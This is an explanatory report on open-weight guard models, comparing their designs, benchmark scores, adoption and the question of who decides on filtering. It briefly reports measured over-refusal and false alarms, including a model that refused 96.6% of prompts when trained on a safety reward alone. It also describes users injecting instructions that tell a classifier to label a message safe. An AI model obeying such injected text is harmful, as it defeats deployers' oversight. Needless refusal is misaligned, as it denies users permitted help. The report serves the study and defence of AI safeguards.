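Open-weight models come without the filters that API platforms run, so several developers also publish guard models to run alongside them. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented Meta's first guard model as an alternative to moderation endpoints such as OpenAI's. The paper criticized those services for enforcing a fixed policy, not letting customers retrain them, and not distinguishing between user prompts and AI responses.

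### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify messages in a conversation as safe or unsafe. Its prompt contains a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.

In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier should output "safe" if instructed to judge the user, whose question is harmless, and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning if instructed to judge the AI. The same model can therefore serve as an input classifier or as an exchange classifier.

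Meta's in-house red team labeled 13,997 prompts and responses for the Llama Guard classifier. To make the model follow whatever list of categories it was given instead of memorizing Meta's, the researchers deleted the violated categories from the list in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". Developers can therefore replace the list without retraining the model. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation test set, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples. OpenAI's own moderation endpoint scored 0.856. Both classifiers have since had successors, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

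Developers often want a score instead of a one-word verdict, so that they can choose their own threshold. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) explains how to get one. The prompt describes a single policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate a raw number called a logit. The score compares the logits for "Yes" and "No":

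p = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no).

With logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. Only the gap between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score. Google's full formula also has one setting that makes scores less extreme and another that pulls them toward 0.5, but Google left both neutral in its published tests. Without calibration, a score of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance of harm.

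Each ShieldGemma prompt covers one policy, so checking a text for four kinds of harm takes four runs. The highest of the four scores becomes the overall score. Each added check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and the errors are independent, the four together wrongly flag 3.9%.

### From Llama Guard to Llama Guard 4

The first Llama Guard had 7 billion parameters and six harm categories, and Meta fine-tuned it only on English. Meta built the second version on the newer Llama 3, and OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B* lists it with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 came in text versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, these cover eight languages and 14 categories.

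A third variant of Llama Guard 3 read images. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* notes that the model's license withheld the main usage rights from companies based in the European Union. People in the EU could still use a product containing the model if a company elsewhere had built it.

Llama Guard 4 followed on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. It has 12 billion parameters, reads text and images together, and runs on one GPU. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of its main models, and training what remained to classify content. Its 14 categories include violent crime, hate, defamation, election misinformation and attacks on the software that runs a model's code. Another category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

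The model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, gives the following results for classifying a main model's answers on Meta's own test set.

| Content | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| Text with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Text with several images | 61% | 9% |

Llama Guard 4 missed almost a third of harmful English answers and more than half of those in other languages. It also flagged one in nine harmless English answers. If 1% of a product's answers were harmful and these rates held, only about 6% of the answers it flagged would be harmful. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic may be lower, since developers tend to put difficult harmless examples in their test sets. Meta averages the results over 13 categories and gives no separate figure for weapons.

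According to the card, checking prompts reduced harmful answers more than checking responses did in some of Meta's internal tests, but it also caused more refusals. Checking only the response gives the main model a chance to answer a dangerous question safely.

In August 2026, Llama Guard 4 was still the latest version listed in the menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page. Prompt Guard is a separate classifier for detecting attacks on the model rather than harmful content.

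### Google, IBM and NVIDIA

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The company trained them mainly on synthetic English text, using six harm categories, and reported results for four: sexual content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. The largest model performed about as well as the smallest. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, the three models scored 0.887, 0.907 and 0.886, from smallest to largest. This helps small companies, because the 2-billion-parameter model is much cheaper to run.

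ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, checks images instead of text. Google's *Safer and Multimodal* describes it as a 4-billion-parameter model that covers sexual content, dangerous content and violence. As of August 2026, Google listed only two generations of ShieldGemma, so its latest guard model for text was two years old.

IBM's guard models check for mistakes as well as harmful content. The first version, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), answers "Yes" or "No" to questions about harmful content and jailbreaks. It can also judge whether the documents a system looks up before answering are relevant and whether they support the answer. IBM trained and tested this version on English. IBM has since added checks for AI agents that call a tool incorrectly or make up information when doing so.

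Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, has 8 billion parameters. In results published by Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models locally, its F1 score on safety tests was 0.79, down slightly from 0.81 for version 3.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. On a test of whether an answer meets several requirements at once, balanced accuracy rose from 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.844. A company that installs Granite Guardian may therefore be using it mainly to check quality, so counting the installation as use of a safety filter could be a mistake.

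NVIDIA builds its current guard model on Google's open-weight Gemma 3. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes the model as a 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads one image and text in 12 languages. It combines two earlier NVIDIA products, an image-and-text classifier and a text classifier that let users supply their own safety policy. With a custom policy, the new model can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

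Turning reasoning on raised the score from 0.72 to 0.83 on policies written for a game developer but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on those for a film production company. NVIDIA also estimated false alarms by running the classifier on three ordinary test sets that it assumed were entirely harmless. The classifier flagged 0.1% of science diagrams, 3% of university-level exam questions and 6% of scanned documents.

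### How Qwen3Guard scores an answer token by token

Most guard models, like OpenAI's moderation endpoint, check only finished answers, so they are poorly suited to products that stream their answers. Alibaba's Qwen team addressed this with Qwen3Guard, a family of models with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters that supports 119 languages and dialects. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two variants. Qwen3Guard-Gen generates a verdict on a complete text, as Llama Guard does, and Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as it arrives.

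The streaming variant needs to know where an answer turns harmful, but most training data label only the answer as a whole. Anthropic had its output classifier predict the final label from every partial answer. The Qwen team instead tried to find the first harmful token:

1. Cut a harmful answer off after a given token, and have several language models finish it in different ways.
2. Run Qwen3Guard-Gen on the completed answers. If it judges at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
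3. Ask another language model whether the text up to that token is already harmful, ignoring what might come next.
4. If both checks agree, mark the first such token and everything after it as harmful.

The third step is necessary because some models continue even a harmless opening in a harmful way.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as harmful. If each token in a harmless 500-token answer had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, flagging answers after a single alarm would flag 39% of them. Requiring two in a row would reduce this to about 0.05%. The real benefit is smaller because neighboring tokens tend to get similar scores.

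Qwen3Guard-Stream also avoids rereading text because it processes each token only once. If Qwen3Guard-Gen checked a 640-token answer every 32 tokens, it would run 20 times and process 6,720 tokens, over ten times the length of the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream's average accuracy is about two points lower because it classifies each token before the rest of the answer is available.

To test the classifier's timing, annotators marked the sentence in which each of 813 answers became harmful. The classifier raised its first flag in that sentence in about 86% of cases. It was less reliable on the rambling reasoning that some models write before they answer, where it flagged the harm within the first 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time.

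Both variants have a third label, "controversial", for content that one product might allow and another forbid. The researchers trained a strict model and a lenient one on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then labeled content controversial where the two models disagreed. A developer can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The nine categories in the Qwen team's safety classifier include "politically sensitive topics", which the team defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. Meta's closest equivalent covers only false information about elections. The Qwen category would be useful to a company that has to follow China's rules for public chatbots.

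### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies content using a policy that the developer supplies in ordinary language, rather than a fixed list of harms. It reasons about how the policy applies before reaching a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating. If the forum later decides to allow jokes about cheating, its staff can change a sentence in the policy without collecting new examples and retraining the model.

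gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of the approach behind OpenAI's internal safety reasoner. It comes in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and reads only text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the results of the company's main test, in which the model had to apply several policies to each item. An item counted as correct only if every label was right.

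| Model | Items with every label right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

The percentages look low partly because the scoring is strict. If each item came with five policies, a model that independently judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. The comparison with the original gpt-oss model is more informative because it shows the extra training helped considerably. The smaller safeguard model did almost as well as the larger one.

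OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what its own reasoner reads, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches, which a small company might be unwilling to pay for.

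A user may also try to manipulate the classifier, for example by adding an instruction to label the message as safe. In a chat test of similar attacks, the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model resisted 51% of attempts, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss model of the same size. OpenAI did not run this test on classification tasks, so the result is a reason for caution but does not measure how often the classifier would fail.

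### The guard models compared

| Guard model | Date | Parameters | Reads | Harms | Languages | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Text | Six categories | English | Open weights |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 2025 | 4 billion | Images | Three categories | — | Open weights |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 billion | Text and images | 14 categories | English and seven others | Llama 4 Community License |
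| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Text | Nine categories | 119 | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | Text | Set by the user | — | Apache 2.0 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | April 2026 | 8 billion | Text | Harmful content, jailbreaks, unsupported answers, tool errors | — | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 4 billion | Text and one image | Standard categories or set by the user | 12 | OpenMDW 1.1 and Gemma terms |

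Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license that allows commercial use and modification. Meta's license has more conditions. For example, companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need Meta's permission.

The scores companies report for their own classifiers are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 out of 100 for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model on English prompts, against 87.0 for the best rival, a multilingual guard model called PolyGuard. But the Qwen average uses whichever of the model's two modes, strict or loose, scored higher on each test set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. Qwen3Guard has a more secure lead on English responses, where it averages 83.6 in strict mode alone, against 79.9 for the best rival.

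The Chinese results have a similar problem. On prompts, Qwen3Guard averaged 85.1 and PolyGuard 68.4, but one of the three test sets was the Qwen team's own collection on political topics that most of the other classifiers were not designed to flag. Without that set, the gap shrinks from about 17 points to five.

The Qwen team's tests also cast doubt on Meta's claim that Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or exceeds version 3. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than version 3 on English prompts (75.9 against 79.4) and much lower on responses in a multilingual set (53.4 against 65.8). However, Qwen is a competitor, and its test sets follow different policies from Meta's. Meta publishes no comparisons with rivals because of such policy differences.

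Newer models do not always score higher. NVIDIA's 2026 model and the older 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard were tested on the same three sets of responses. NVIDIA reports F1 scores of 85, 77 and 87 for its model, and the Qwen team reports 86, 80 and 93 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The two teams ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little.

### Which open-weight releases come with a guard model

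Some developers release a guard model with a main model, while others add one months later or leave the choice of safeguard to the user. In this table, a dash means the point is unsettled.

| Main model | Guard model from the same developer | Guidance to users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Llama Guard 4, later that month | Meta describes the two as designed to work together |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | ShieldGemma 2, the same day, for images only | Google promoted the two together |
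| Gemma 4 (2026) | No new one listed as of August 2026 | Model card encourages safeguards but names no guard model |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard, about three months later | — |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Qwen3Guard, later in 2025 | — |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Apparently no new one | — |
| Granite 4.1 (April 2026) | Granite Guardian 4.1, in the same collection | IBM presents it as an added layer of protection |
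| DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Mistral models | — | — |

Meta and IBM pair their safety classifiers most closely with their open-weight models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as designed to work with the Llama 4 models, and IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* announces language and guard models as a single collection. Meta's 2023 guide for Llama 2 already recommended that products check all inputs and outputs.

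Google's more recent advice is less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card encourages developers to "exercise caution" and add safeguards that suit their product. It links to a general toolkit for responsible use, but the card's instructions for running the model load only Gemma 4, so a developer who follows them will have a working chatbot with no separate classifier.

The available evidence for DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and Mistral concerns filters that run on the companies' own services and do not come with the weights. A company that runs a downloaded Mistral model could send its text to Mistral's moderation endpoint, but would have to set this up itself.

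A developer whose model has no matching guard model can also use another publisher's with little difficulty. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* advertises Granite Guardian for use with any AI model, and the other guard models need only the text or images they are checking. A developer could put Qwen3Guard in front of Gemma 4, or Llama Guard in front of a DeepSeek model. The table therefore shows how much publishers encourage classifiers, but it doesn't measure how many of their users run one.

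### Why a separate classifier binds only those who run it

An open-weight model runs with or without a safety classifier. To add one, the operator has to download it, allocate memory for it, send it each prompt or answer, and write code that acts on its output. The Llama 4 license requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy but does not require them to run Llama Guard.

Memory requirements give operators a reason not to run a safety classifier. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Gemma 4 31B takes up about 61 gigabytes, and Llama Guard 4 would add another 24. The smallest Gemma 4 model has about 5 billion parameters and can run on a phone, but Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, more than twice as many. The smallest Qwen3Guard, at just over one gigabyte, is a more realistic choice for phones.

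Guard models help operators who want to prevent abuse. For example, a school that runs its own chatbot can use one to catch pupils' attempts to get harmful answers. But a guard model offers no protection if the operator is the one seeking those answers, so the main model's own behavior matters more. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which is how many people will run it.

A guard model that the publisher uses during training can still have some effect on a main model that runs without it. The Qwen team rewarded a small Qwen3 model for answers that Qwen3Guard judged safe. With that reward alone, the model refused 96.6% of a set of mostly harmful prompts. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and a guard model from another developer judged 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. As with other refusal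 training, the improvement is part of the weights that people download. Someone may also download a guard model for training and never use it to filter users' messages.

### Whether the publisher or the deployer should decide

Publishers generally leave decisions about a classifier's use to whoever deploys it. OpenAI says in its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard that developers decide "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions. Meta's license makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model is appropriate for their purpose. NVIDIA (2026) makes users responsible for obeying the law, though it also calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" in its model card.

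The main argument for this arrangement is that the deployer knows what the product is for. Llama Guard 4 has a category for specialized medical, legal or financial advice, which a toy company might want to block but a clinic would need to allow. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* accordingly tells developers to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds.

The Qwen team's results support the argument that imposing one setting on everyone would make the filter worse for some users. On one set of English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The better mode changed because the people who labeled the two sets disagreed about what counts as harmful.

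The objection to publishing a safety classifier separately from the model is that it makes safety optional. The publisher gets credit for offering the classifier, while a deployer that is careless or short of money can leave it out, and users may never know. Licenses that disclaim responsibility also protect the publisher, so safety is not its only reason for leaving the decision to deployers.

The publishers' argument is a good reason to let deployers adjust a filter, but a weaker reason to ship a model with no filter switched on. A publisher of open weights could include a small guard model in its standard installation code, switched on by default and adjustable like Azure's filters. Anyone could delete it, but some deployers who would never have added a filter would probably leave it in place.

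Such a default would help least with weapons and serious cyberattacks, because a person who wants help with these would remove the classifier. The argument about differing needs hardly applies here, since few deployers have a legitimate reason to allow help with a biological weapon. The publisher's main decisions about these harms are what to train the model to refuse and whether to publish the weights at all, and both come before release. OpenAI does not recommend using gpt-oss-safeguard itself as a chatbot, but it tested how the model behaves as one because anyone could use it that way. It also concluded that its earlier study of worst-case misuse of gpt-oss applied to the new models, since it had trained them without additional biology or cybersecurity data.

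## How many application builders run a classifier

Companies that build on someone else's model often have to decide for themselves whether to add a safety classifier. There appears to be no reliable count of how many do. The available numbers mostly measure related things, such as how often people download a guard model.

### American companies running Chinese models

The number of application builders that run a classifier matters more as companies move to models they can run themselves. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that these models are already widespread in the American economy but that much of their use is "hard to track". A company can download a model, adapt it and rename it without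 telling anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.

The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and serving. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), a report for the cybersecurity news site The Record, lists the companies' uses as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

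Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Running the models in the US makes customer data much less likely to reach China, but it also means the models run without the filters on Alibaba's own cloud service. Airbnb's assistant therefore has no separate classifier unless Airbnb or its hosting company adds one.

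Airbnb has an obvious reason to screen an assistant that talks to the public, and it may well do so. But the investigation focused mainly on the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorized distillation, and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the findings. In an earlier release, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, the committee asserted that the models "lack guardrails" against malicious users, but DoorDash could still have put a filter around them.

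Cursor is a harder case because OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated their cyber classifiers on programming tools like it, but those classifiers do not cover models built on Moonshot's Kimi, such as Cursor's Composer 2. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere, Cursor's parent, disclosed the connection to Kimi only after releasing Composer 2. According to the committees, an independent developer had already identified the underlying model. When a company does not initially name its base model, its silence about filters is only weak evidence that it has none.

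The same gap exists when a company runs an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. The committees' concerns about Chinese influence are a separate issue.

### Downloads of guard models

Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, shows a download count for each model. Comparing a guard model's count with that of the main model it accompanies seems like a natural way to estimate adoption.

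The guard figures in the table below come from the Hugging Face listings for Qwen's smallest guard model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, and Meta's Llama Guard 4. The listing for the larger main model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025), showed 3.6 million downloads a month in September 2025 and 4.6 million by March 2026. The other two main-model figures come from Tech for Dev's *gpt-oss-20b*, a third-party page that labels them "all-time" but probably copies the monthly counter.

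| Guard model | Monthly downloads | Main model | Monthly downloads | Guard downloads per 1,000 of the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 1,334,225 (June 2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | 19.8 million (undated) | 67 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 59,013 (June 2026) | gpt-oss-20b | 8.1 million (undated) | 7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5,595 (August 2026) | gpt-oss-120b | 4,624,125 (March 2026) | 1 |
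| Llama Guard 4 | 76,428 (May 2026) | Llama 4 | — | — |

The highest ratio is more than 50 times the lowest. It is tempting to conclude that between 0.1% and 7% of builders run a classifier, but the ratios don't support this. Suppose a share *a* of the operators who run a main model also run its matching guard model. If each of them downloads the guard *g* times a month, and each operator downloads the main model *m* times, then

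guard downloads / main-model downloads = a × g / m.

For gpt-oss-20b, the left side is about 0.7%. The share of operators running the guard is then 7% if they download the main model ten times as often as the guard, and 0.07% if they download the guard ten times as often as the main model. Nobody has published *g* or *m*.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, warns that automated test pipelines, bots and repeated downloads inflate download totals, particularly for small models. A pipeline that fetches a fresh copy 50 times a day adds about 1,500 downloads a month without protecting any users, while a company that downloads the same model once and screens millions of messages with it adds only one. Automated tests may account for some of Qwen3Guard's 1.3 million downloads, since programmers use models of its size, 0.6 billion parameters, in such tests. The main model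 beside it is just as small, so its count is probably inflated too.

*The ATOM Report* also finds that download counts correlate strongly with all the other usage data available. That is a good reason to trust them for broad comparisons between popular model families. It is weaker support for using them to measure guard model adoption, because guard models and chatbots can be used quite differently.

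Matching classifiers to models is another problem. A builder who runs gpt-oss can pair it with Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation endpoint or a home-made filter, none of which would show up in the gpt-oss row. OpenAI also recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for labeling online content as well as for filtering language models, so some downloads probably go to forums and social networks that want to moderate people's posts.

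Builders can also use a guard model without downloading it. In April 2026, DeepInfra, OpenRouter and Groq were selling access to Meta's Llama Guard 4 for $0.18 to $0.20 per million tokens. At that price, checking a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each costs about $200, so cost alone is unlikely to stop a small company. Hugging Face's download count doesn't include this hosted use. The count was about 774,000 for the model's first year, or roughly 65,000 a month, and recent months have been only slightly higher.

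The available figure for ShieldGemma covers only TensorBlock's *shieldgemma-2b-GGUF*, a copy repackaged for ordinary computers, which had 217 downloads in a month. This is almost no help in estimating how many people use Google's original.

Download comparisons also depend on whether attack detectors count as guard models, since they may not flag a plainly worded request for something harmful. In September 2026, Hugging Face's record for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a version of Meta's attack detector, showed 4,494,080 downloads but did not give the period they covered. That is nearly as many as gpt-oss-120b had in a month and about 59 times as many as Llama Guard 4. Including it would support the argument that guard models are as popular as the models they protect.

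### Classifiers in public code

Searching public software for calls to a moderation service or guard model would better show what builders do, but no published study seems to have done this on a large scale. One of the nearest is *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 2,874 discussions into nine categories to learn what developers find difficult. Developers who add the moderation endpoint without trouble have no reason to post, so even a precise count of moderation questions would be a better measure of how many developers struggle with the endpoint than of how many use it.

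Hugging Face's record for Prompt Guard lists 31 public applications that use the classifier, a small example of what a code search would find. Eleven are named after the classifier, which suggests they are demonstrations. Others include a leaderboard for comparing tokenizers, a "chatgpt_clone_with_guardrails" and "CAI_assignment2", which is presumably coursework. A few may have real users, but the list is poor evidence of products protected by the classifier. The lists for Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-120b can't be compared because both show exactly 100 applications, probably the display limit.

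A count of classifiers in daily use may include some that don't screen chatbot users' messages. *OneShield* (2025) describes how IBM used its own safety detectors on InstructLab, an open-source project that lets volunteers contribute training examples for language models. A bot checked each proposed contribution for problems such as sexual language and harassment, flagged possible violations and held up the automatic merge until a person had looked. This deployment can block contributions to a training set, but it doesn't screen messages from chatbot users.

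A code search would also miss filters that need no code, such as Azure's defaults, and most commercial code, which is private. These omissions lower the count, while abandoned projects and coursework raise it, so the direction of the overall error is hard to guess.

### Surveys and companies' own accounts

Researchers could ask application builders directly about their private code, but no one seems to have published a survey of a representative sample on whether a classifier checks their traffic. Answers to a less specific question could easily be misread.

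Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Asked "Do you have guardrails in place?", a company may answer yes because it has written safety instructions into its prompt, masks credit card numbers or limits which employees can use the tool, none of which is a safety classifier. A person answering for a large company may also have only one product in mind. DoorDash uses 25 Chinese model families, and a company like it could truthfully answer yes if it filtered only one chatbot.

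The sponsor matters because companies that sell guardrails have a reason to commission surveys and an easy source of respondents in their own mailing lists. Suppose 30% of builders run a classifier, and those builders are three times as likely to answer as the rest. The survey would then report

(0.30 × 3) / (0.30 × 3 + 0.70) ≈ 56%,

almost double the true figure, even if everyone answered honestly. A vendor might prefer a low number, since a large unprotected market is good for sales, and could get one by asking only about dedicated commercial products.

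Accounts from named products avoid vague wording, but they may not be representative. OpenAI, for example, chose which users of its moderation endpoint to name. Companion apps, homework helpers and chatbots for children perhaps have the strongest reasons to screen both user inputs and model outputs. A published description from one of them would be useful evidence about that app but would reveal little about the rest of the market, because an app without a filter is unlikely to say so.

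The House investigation shows that better answers about classifier use are possible. Congressional investigators chose the companies, requested documents and received written replies, and DoorDash listed its deployed models using a clear spending threshold. The investigators could have used the same letters to ask which of those models had a classifier, what it read and whether it could block content.

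### The range the evidence supports

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own misuse classifiers on most API traffic to their recent models, whether or not the builder adds a classifier. It is unclear how many builders use general content filters, or run classifiers on models they host themselves.

For self-hosted models, the evidence is compatible with almost any share of builders running a classifier, from a few percent to well over half. The share would be near the low end if most guard-model downloads come from tests and research and few builders bother with free services. It would be near the high end if many builders rely on a hosting company's filters or ask an ordinary language model to judge each message, as the two developers on OpenAI's forum did. Counts of guard-model downloads would miss both practices.

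The share also depends on whether we count applications or conversations. If the ten largest of 1,000 applications handle 90% of conversations and only those ten run a classifier, then 1% of applications and 90% of conversations have one. Large companies have more staff and more to lose from a scandal, so the share of conversations is probably higher than the share of applications.

### A study that would settle it

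The easiest way to learn more would be for companies to publish data they already hold. Microsoft presumably knows how many Azure customers have weakened or removed the default filters, AWS how many Bedrock requests name a guardrail, and OpenAI how many API accounts call its moderation endpoint. These three figures, published as percentages with a date and a definition, would be more informative than all the download counts, though they would not cover self-hosted models.

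To cover those, researchers could draw a random sample from a list of AI products that are open to the public, with separate samples for closed APIs, cloud-hosted open models and self-hosted ones. For each product they would ask which model it runs, whether a classifier reads the input, the output or both, what share of traffic it covers, and whether it blocks or only logs. The sample need not be large. For a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence,

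n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

products in each group would be enough.

Getting answers would be harder. If 40% of the companies replied and half of those had a classifier, the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the companies that didn't reply had one, to 80%, if all of them did. The researchers would therefore need a high response rate. They would also have to inspect settings and logs at some of the companies to check the answers.

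A legal requirement could help with both. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, so that buyers know which models they are running. If that list had to include guard models and other classifiers, a regulator could count them.

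## Independent tests of guard models and filtered products

A company deciding whether to add a classifier needs to know how much harmful content it would catch, how many harmless messages it would block and how much it would delay responses. Developers' own figures are a poor guide because each developer picks its own tests. Outside researchers have tested many guard models on the same data, and others have attacked the chatbots directly.

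### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in 2026, compares 15 models on 7,232 prompts. The models include OpenAI's moderation endpoint, guard models from most of the main publishers, and two general-purpose gpt-oss models that Artificial Analysis instructed to act as classifiers.

The prompts come from three public collections. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic, and WildGuardTest supplies 1,699 prompts, some of them synthetic. The other 450 are from XSTest, a handwritten set that includes 250 harmless prompts with words common in dangerous requests. A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program would be an example.

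Artificial Analysis reports each model's recall, the share of harmful content it catches, and specificity, the share of safe content it allows. Some models catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones, so it concludes that no classifier is best for every product. It suggests favoring recall for child safety or medical tools and specificity for social platforms and creative tools.

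The headline score is an average F1, which depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are in each set. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and allows 95% of harmless ones on every set would score 0.92 on XSTest but only 0.70 on ToxicChat. Harmless messages outnumber toxic ones by 13 to 1 in ToxicChat, so false alarms make up more of the flags. Artificial Analysis gives the three sets equal weight, so the average does not predict how a classifier would do on a particular product's traffic.

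NVIDIA was a partner in the benchmark and made four of the 15 models. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it used, so a competitor could repeat the test. The partnership is still a reason to give little weight to small differences between NVIDIA's models and the rest. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, may also have an advantage, because the institute also made WildGuardTest.

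Artificial Analysis measured delay by sending each model 450 prompts, one at a time. It ran most of the models on powerful data-center chips, so a busy product on cheaper hardware would probably be slower. It reached OpenAI's endpoint over the internet, which makes that timing hard to compare with the others. A product can often hide the delay from an input check by running the check alongside the main model. The delay from an output check is harder to hide because the product may have to hold back the answer, but this benchmark tested only prompts.

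### Harms that moderation services were not built to find

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on a wider range of harms. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard.) They collected over 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and social media, and extracted more than 1,000 rules. They then used language models to write examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company.

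The table shows recall for six of the classifiers. The social media column covers messaging and posting platforms.

| Classifier | Social media | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3 billion parameters) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 75.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 29.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 51.9% |
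| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 14.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The lowest scores in finance and law are unsurprising because some of the misuse in those fields, such as a request for help with money laundering, falls outside Microsoft's four standard harm categories. A bank that relied on this filter would have almost no protection against financial misuse, even if the classifier worked as designed. The low scores on social media rules are more worrying because those rules overlap more with what the services are meant to detect.

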